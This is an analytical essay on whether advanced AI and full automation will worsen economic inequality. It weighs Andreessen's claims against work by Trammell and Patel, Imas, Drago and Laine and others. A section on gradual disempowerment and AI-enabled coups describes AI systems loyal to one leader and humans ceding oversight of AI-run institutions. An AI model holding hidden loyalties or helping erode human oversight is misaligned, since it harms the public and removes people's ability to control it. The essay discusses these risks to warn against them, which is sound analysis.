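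Once nearly all income comes from assets, income becomes about as unequal as ownership. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But poorer people hold much of their wealth in their homes, and ordinary houses contribute nothing to robot factories. Company shares are likely to gain more value, and the Gini coefficient for publicly traded stock is probably well above 0.9.

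Inequality could then keep growing, because the rich save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. Private companies held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now.

Competition among AI companies would not prevent this inequality. It would keep the price of AI close to its cost, but under full automation that cost consists of payments to the owners of chips, robots, power plants and land. Trammell and Patel accept that most of the profit from a new technology usually goes to firms other than its developers, but the shareholders of those firms are mostly the same rich households that own shares in the developers.

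Poor countries might lose their main way of catching up. They have grown faster than rich ones in recent decades by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive. As Korinek and Stiglitz pointed out in 2021, this stops working when the equipment can run without workers. A country with little capital would then stay relatively poor even if all its citizens had excellent chatbots.

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries, could keep inequality from becoming extreme. They do not say when full automation will come.

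### Will people still pay for people?

Technology analyst Ben Thompson replied to Trammell and Patel in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He doubts that such a capable AI would stay under human control, or that today's property rights would survive such abundance. He also asks why it would matter who owned the robots if everyone's material needs were met. But the robots would supply everyone only if their owners chose to, customers paid, or governments required it. And new property rights that gave everyone a claim on the robots would be a form of redistribution, which Trammell and Patel recommend.

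Thompson's argument about work is stronger. In 1810, 81 percent of Americans worked in agriculture, and two centuries later about 1 percent did. People moved into better-paid jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. He expects this to happen again because people want some things, including art, conversation and romance, from other people, even if a machine is better at the task. His example is podcasting, but a few hosts attract most of the listeners, so such work may pay very unequally.

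Imas has tried to make this idea testable. He uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. A patient might let machines handle the tests and paperwork but pay extra for a doctor to explain the diagnosis. If people eventually have all the machine-made goods they want, they will spend the rest of their money on such services, and labor's share of income could rise.

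In one of his experiments, participants bid real money for an art print. They bid much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if AI had. They bid much less for the human-made print when it was one of 500, but the number of copies made no difference to their bids for the AI version.

Trammell accepts the logic but expects the opposite result. A Mongolian centuries ago might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, yurts and yogurt and would spend all their extra money on singers. Instead, people found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. The answer depends on whether new machine-made goods will appear faster than people tire of the old ones. Imas says economists lack the data on consumer demand to settle this.

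### Housing, education and health care

Andreessen also claims that today's inequality comes from the sectors that resist technology most. He had already argued in March 2023 that technology cuts prices where regulators allow it, while the prices of education, health care and housing soar because innovation there is "virtually forbidden" (Fortune, 2023). He predicted that a wall-sized television would cost $100 and a four-year degree $1 million. A guest essay in Daily Maverick, a South African news outlet, found his case on inequality a little less convincing than his others.

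He is right that these prices matter. Poor families cannot easily do without housing or health care, so rising prices can widen the gap in living standards even if incomes do not change. Housing may also have made income more unequal. The economist Matthew Rognlie found in 2015 that housing accounted for nearly all of the rise in capital's share of income in large rich economies since 1948, after subtracting depreciation. Limits on building are plausibly part of the reason.

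Regulation is one reason services such as teaching and nursing become expensive, but their prices would rise even in a free market because of what economists call the Baumol effect. A teacher cannot teach many more children than a teacher could a century ago, yet schools have to pay enough to keep her from leaving for an industry where productivity has grown.

Andreessen goes too far when he writes in his a16z essay that inequality is "just not being driven by technology". Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2022 that automation of routine tasks accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure between 1980 and 2016. Smith warns that studies like theirs compare groups of workers and cannot measure the effect on the whole economy. He adds that, in their earlier work, investment in information technology generally had no effect or a positive one on jobs and wages.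 The size of technology's contribution is therefore uncertain, but the evidence does not justify ruling it out. AI could reduce inequality in living standards by making tutoring and medical advice cheap, as Andreessen hopes, while ownership of companies stayed just as concentrated.

### The labor share, jobs and fortunes so far

American workers' share of income is at a record low on two different measures. One of them, a Bureau of Labor Statistics series that begins in 1947, was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). That series covers nonfarm businesses and peaked at 66.2 percent in 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) notes that corporate profits rose 9 percent in the same quarter, but it mistakenly calls the 52.8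 percent a share of GDP.

Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a broader measure: employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income. This measure leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work, which the nonfarm business series tries to include, so the two numbers do not show that the labor share fell by three points in one quarter. On the broader measure, 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 in which employees receive less than half of the economy's income.

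AI cannot have caused most of the decline in the US labor share of national income. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates its start to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), more than two decades before ChatGPT became widely used. Imas cites research that finds no long-run decline if the accounting rules are held constant. However, a 2025 study that Growiec and colleagues cite provides some evidence that AI development lowered the labor share across European regions.

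The clearest signs that AI is affecting jobs are among young workers. Using American payroll records through September 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers held steady. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from Germany's ifo Institute, also reports falling employment among early-career workers in exposed occupations and stable employment overall. In France, Banque de France's *Generative AI* found a sharper drop in permanent hiring of young people in exposed occupations, but no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

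*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. These results are compatible, since young people who cannot get one kind of job may find another.

Pay may be changing before employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study by the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations using records of how people use Claude. They found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the most exposed occupations, but no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, with no significant change for top earners. If this holds up, it is evidence against the idea that AI helps people at the bottom the most, although the customer-support research measured performance rather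 than pay.

AI has already produced large fortunes. Forbes estimated the wealth of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, at about $21 billion in early 2023 and $99 billion two years later. Other people can share in such gains by owning stock, but few own much. Trammell and Patel cite 2023 figures showing that the richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the public stock that households hold, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, and the poorer half own 1 percent. If every share rose by the same percentage, the richest tenth would receive 93 cents of every dollar households gained.

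## Do the owners of AI still need customers and workers?

A common defense of Andreessen's conclusion is that companies need customers, so leaving the public with no money would hurt the companies' owners. Built In's *Will Agentic AI Actually Crash the Global Economy in 2 Years?* describes falling household demand as a "natural brake" because when revenue drops, companies spend less on AI and automation slows. If this is right, it supplies Andreessen's unstated fifth premise, that people will continue to have income to spend.

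Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, quotes Martin Ford, who drew a much darker conclusion from the same idea. Ford warned that a mass-market economy "must ultimately go into decline" once machines take most jobs, because workers are also the buyers. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published a similar scenario, in which layoffs reduce spending and lower spending leads to more layoffs. Fortune (2026) reported a rebuttal from the trading firm Citadel Securities, which accused Citrini of misunderstanding both macroeconomics and how companies adopt technology.

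None of these writers was replying to Andreessen. Ford and the defenders both assume that the economy needs the public's spending, but Imas's analysis suggests that it probably does not.

### When lost wages shrink the economy

Imas starts with an island where ten owners hire 100 workers to catch fish and pick coconuts. Each owner wants ten fish and ten coconuts a day and no more. Once machines do all the work, the workers earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The island then sells only 200 items a day, although its machines could supply 10,000.

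His model turns this into arithmetic. If companies produce only what people buy, and nobody invests, output is

Y = κ / (1 − m),

where κ is what people would spend regardless of their income and m is the part of each extra dollar of income that they spend. Workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 20. When workers get 60 percent of income, m is 0.62, and with κ at 38, output is 100. Suppose AI then cuts the labor share to 5 percent, so that m falls to 0.235. Goods get 30 percent cheaper, but people already have most of what they want, so κ rises only to 40. Output falls to about 52.

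This slump happens only if people soon have enough and the owners' savings sit idle. If cheaper goods raised κ to 80 instead of 40, output would stay at 100 even with no wages. Investment could also keep output at 100, but people in the example would buy 63.5, so owners would have to spend the other 36.5 on new machines. In a version of the model that includes investment, Imas finds that investment has to rise from 15 percent of output to more than half, which he considers unrealistic unless many more profitable investments appear.

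AI that could do any job would probably create those investments. In their 2026 interview, Patel called it "crazy" to imagine that people with such AI would not want to build more data centers and chip factories. Trammell had already told Imas that the conditions for a shrinking economy were very implausible. Imas agreed, though he still expects weak demand to slow growth somewhat.

Imas also discusses a model by the economist Seth Benzell and colleagues in which workers matter as savers. When software replaces programmers, wages fall, young people save less, and the country has less capital. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level. With a higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. Rich owners who save most of their income would presumably make the bad outcome less likely.

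Andreessen (2023) argues in *Why AI Will Save the World* that there will always be new work because, as Milton Friedman said, "Human wants and needs are endless." But the owners of AI also have endless wants. If their demand alone can absorb whatever the machines produce, companies can prosper without selling to anyone else.

### Owners who sell to owners

Suppose Ada owns companies that build data centers, Ben owns companies that make robots, and machines do all the work. This year Ada sells Ben $100 billion worth of data centers, which he uses to run his robots and design better ones. Ben sells Ada $100 billion worth of robots. She puts most of them to work building data centers and keeps a few to staff her yacht. If the new equipment lets both of them produce 20 percent more every year, in ten years each will be selling about $620 billion a year without having paid any wages or sold anything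 to the public.

Ada would also be willing to sell a chatbot to all 8 billion people, as Andreessen's first premise predicts. But she can sell it only to people who can pay, and her fortune does not depend on those sales.

Some billionaires already behave a bit like Ada. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits and spend his share, but prefers to let the company build more data centers. Trammell expects people like that to own most of the wealth in the long run. Some of the customers may not be people. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes companies that are owned by humans, run by AIs, and able to hold property and sign contracts. The proposal is meant to make AIs legally accountable, but such a company would also buy computing power and energy.

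Falling prices would help the public, but they would not reach zero, because production still needs energy, land and raw materials. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick adds that countries with lithium or cobalt could form a cartel, as oil exporters did.

Access to AI would not guarantee anyone an income either. If a designer uses a free AI model to make logos, her customers can use the same model and stop paying her. She needs something they lack, such as a reputation, a license or a chip of her own.

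Andreessen's best case assumes that consumers would still have money to spend. In July 2023, according to Fortune, he imagined AI that could do anything a person can, American growth of 100 percent a year, and a "cornucopia" of spending power for consumers, provided that the benefits reached the whole population. The profit motive gives owners a reason to sell to people who have money, but it doesn't explain where people without wages would get any.

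### States and companies that no longer need people

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that people would lose power as well as wages. In their account, governments build schools and courts partly because educated, secure citizens pay more tax, and companies treat skilled workers well because rivals would hire them away. If AI did the work, companies would have no reason to hire people, and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies. Drago and Laine do not mention Andreessen, but they directly challenge his fourth premise, because everyone could have an excellent chatbot and still have no bargaining power.

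Drago and Laine compare AI to oil. Governments that live on oil money often neglect their people, a pattern economists call the resource curse, though some do not. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both autocracies with similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut child mortality from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while Equatorial Guinea's fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, think rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and armed drones to remove that fear.

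The argument treats government spending too much like an investment. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensions and medical care for retired people who will never return to work, partly because retired people vote. So losing economic usefulness would be most dangerous where people's votes had also stopped counting.

The shift that Drago and Laine predict would show up in the sources of government revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. The United States is still far from depending on AI companies for its revenue. By Butterick's figures, income taxes supplied 48 percent of federal revenue in 2023 and payroll taxes another 36 percent.

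### Gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which is not a reply to Andreessen either. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot run without human workers, officials, soldiers and audiences. As AI replaces these people, institutions can gradually stop serving human interests, even if nobody plans it.

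Competition could take control even from the owners of AI, though Drago and Laine expect owners to keep it for some time. Suppose a bank's human directors review every decision its AI managers make. A rival that skips the review moves faster and takes the bank's customers, so the directors stop reviewing. They keep their shares and titles but no longer understand or steer the bank. Trammell gave this idea some support when he told Patel that the human monopoly on judging and lawmaking is probably "transitional", because more efficient political systems run by AI would tend to outcompete the others.

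The drift is hard to test because every step looks like an ordinary improvement. People could use AI to resist it, for example by having their own models check what a bank or ministry is doing. That would work only if their models were good enough and the institution had to answer their questions.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a deliberate seizure of power. Leaders have always needed many people's cooperation, and a coup can fail because soldiers or officials refuse to take part. A small group with AI that could do those people's jobs would not need their consent. The danger is greatest if the AI is loyal to one leader or one group has much better AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend checking AI systems for hidden loyalties and preventing any small group from having sole access to the most capable ones.

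They too make an independent argument, but Andreessen's second premise is a partial answer to it. If the best AI spread quickly to everyone, no group would stay far ahead. But companies have sometimes held back their strongest models, and even a short lead might be enough. Wide access to chatbots would also do little to stop a government that already had an obedient robot army.

### A product and a control layer

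In his essay, Andreessen calls AI "a computer program like any other" and compares selling it to selling cars. But he also expects it to be "the control layer for everything in the world", and he writes that how it is allowed to operate may matter more than anything ever has. The writer Alan Jacobs, in notes on a copy of the essay, complained that its description of AI changes every couple of pages.

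The two descriptions have different implications for power. Someone who buys a car decides where to drive it, but an AI company usually runs its model on its own computers and decides what the model will do for each customer. If OpenAI changed how ChatGPT ranks news sources, it could influence more than a billion people within a week without raising prices or turning anyone away.

Andreessen recognizes this danger when activists or China's Communist Party hold control, and he says the Party sees AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control". But he gives no reason why private owners could not misuse the same control layer, beyond his general faith in competition.

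Butterick thinks AI strengthens existing concentrations of capital. One of his examples is the mechanical tomato harvester, which only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Andreessen could fairly answer that AI is cheap, unlike the harvester, and that more productive farms sell cheaper tomatoes. But the harvester shows that a machine can raise output and still leave an industry with far fewer owners.

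Butterick does not name Andreessen, but he quotes a venture capitalist who predicted that physical goods would become "as cheap as pencils", a line that Fortune (2023) traced to Andreessen's manifesto. For the sake of argument, Butterick accepts that AI will make people materially better off. He then predicts that AI companies will provide much of what people live on, as employers did in old company towns, and that people will side with their provider against the government. The American government cannot take away people's unemployment benefits for criticizing it, but a company could cut off its critics.

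This is a guess about how companies will behave. No AI company supports a population in this way today, and Butterick himself writes that AI companies still need the public more than the public needs them. But if he is right about the future, plentiful goods would make people more dependent, the opposite of what Andreessen means when he says AI leaves its customers "empowered".

### Competition, open models and regulation

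Andreessen would answer most of these fears by pointing to competition. In his essay, he proposes that big AI companies, startups and open-source developers should all be free to build AI as fast as they can, and that governments should not protect any of them from the others.

This works only if the market can support several companies. In a *natural monopoly*, such as a city's water pipes, one company can serve everyone more cheaply than two. If training a leading AI model cost $10 billion and serving customers cost little, two companies would spend $20 billion to do what one could do for $10 billion, and the smaller one might not survive. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib reject this description in *AI Is Not A Natural Monopoly*. So far the market fits their view, since several companies sell strong models and customers switch easily. But even without a monopoly, five or six companies could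 make most decisions about AI.

Open models could spread control further, because people can run them on their own computers without a company's permission. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, accepts that people could lose their rights once the economy no longer needs their work, and proposes making AI available to everyone. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, say this could fail if the best closed models stay ahead, or if only people with capital can profit from open ones.

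Vincent and colleagues also point out that competition can hurt the people whose work AI depends on. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price toward zero, and journalists or researchers cannot earn a living from it. Vincent and colleagues want such people to bargain collectively over the use of their work. This would give some of them an income and some power over AI companies, but only while those companies needed new human work.

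Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz have made startups a political cause. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) extend Andreessen's earlier complaint about the big banks to dominant companies in general, blaming those companies' influence over regulation for "government-enforced monopolies and cartels". Regulation can indeed protect dominant companies. A $10 million safety audit would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with $20 billion, but it could bankrupt a startup with $5 million. A law can avoid this by exempting small developers, although the exemption is useful only if other companies cannot easily use it to evade the law.

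Their argument also weakens Andreessen's claim in the manifesto that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels." Andreessen and Horowitz observe that today's dominant companies were once startups that won in the market and then used politics to keep rivals out. So a company that succeeds in a free market can gain the means to end free competition there. Repealing rules that protect big companies would help, but those companies would still have the wealth to lobby for new ones.

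Ada and Ben could still trade with each other even if AI companies competed perfectly. Competition would limit what any seller could charge or demand, but it would not give a person without wages an income or a vote.

### Democracy after full automation

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about politics than about markets. They argue that full automation should make redistribution easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now hesitate to tax people heavily because high taxes could discourage them from working hard and starting companies, but that reason disappears when machines do both. Voters also tend to regard income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages.

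Other scholars doubt that democracy would last. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that it spread because industrialization gave economic power to large groups of workers who could organize. If so, workers who lose that power may eventually lose the vote. *The Intelligence Curse* recommends developing technologies that keep people relevant. Trammell and Patel think trying to keep human labor essential forever is hopeless.

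Trammell and Patel suggest that people can have power because they can cause damage, even if they are no longer needed for production. They compare power to fitness, which people used to get from physical work and now have to get from the gym. A society could likewise find new ways to spread power deliberately. But the comparison does not show how, and the ability to cause damage is an uneasy basis for democracy. A weapon that gives ordinary people leverage could also kill them, and a government with good enough surveillance could take it away. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a robotic military would make revolts easier to suppress.

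Oil states offer some evidence about whether established democracies can survive a change like this. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies did not. Norway is the best-known exception. Butterick, however, describes Venezuela as a stable democracy from 1958 until the 1990s, before Hugo Chávez used oil money to build support and weaken the courts.

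A democracy that survived would still have trouble taxing capital, because owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor puts all new money into the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that at a return of 5 percent a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about a decade. At 100 percent, which rapid automation might make possible, this would take no more than a year. Robot factories could also go almost anywhere, since they would not need local workers. Trammell and Patel therefore think countries would have to coordinate their taxes.

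### An income or a share of the capital

Governments could give people money or capital. A universal basic income pays everyone a regular sum, and a negative income tax tops up low incomes. Either could help people as soon as it became law. But Imas worries that if people live on government checks and have no work to fall back on, whoever wins the next election could stop the payments.

Imas prefers to give every citizen a share in a fund that owns companies and pays dividends. Alaska already pays residents from a fund built on oil money. He would forbid people to sell their shares, since someone who sold in an emergency could end up with neither wages nor capital. If the shares came with votes, citizens would also have some say over the companies. Trammell and Patel likewise argue that only redistributing capital itself would keep control of production widely spread.

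Public ownership has its own problems. Trammell suggested that governments could use a broad tax to buy shares and give them to the public. They would need to buy shares in many companies, because today's leading AI company could fail while an obscure robotics company took over its business. Butterick warns that a government with a stake in AI companies might regulate them too lightly. And if the state keeps the shares and pays out only the dividends, people depend on the government just as they would with a basic income. Personal shares are safer, though a government that can ignore the courts can seize those too.

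A fund also takes a long time to build. Norway's is worth more than $300,000 per citizen after decades of oil wealth, and a 4 percent return would pay each person about $12,000 a year. Returns might be much higher in an automated economy, but assets would also cost more once everyone expected those returns. A country that wanted its citizens to live on such a fund would do better to start buying assets while most of them still had wages to tax.
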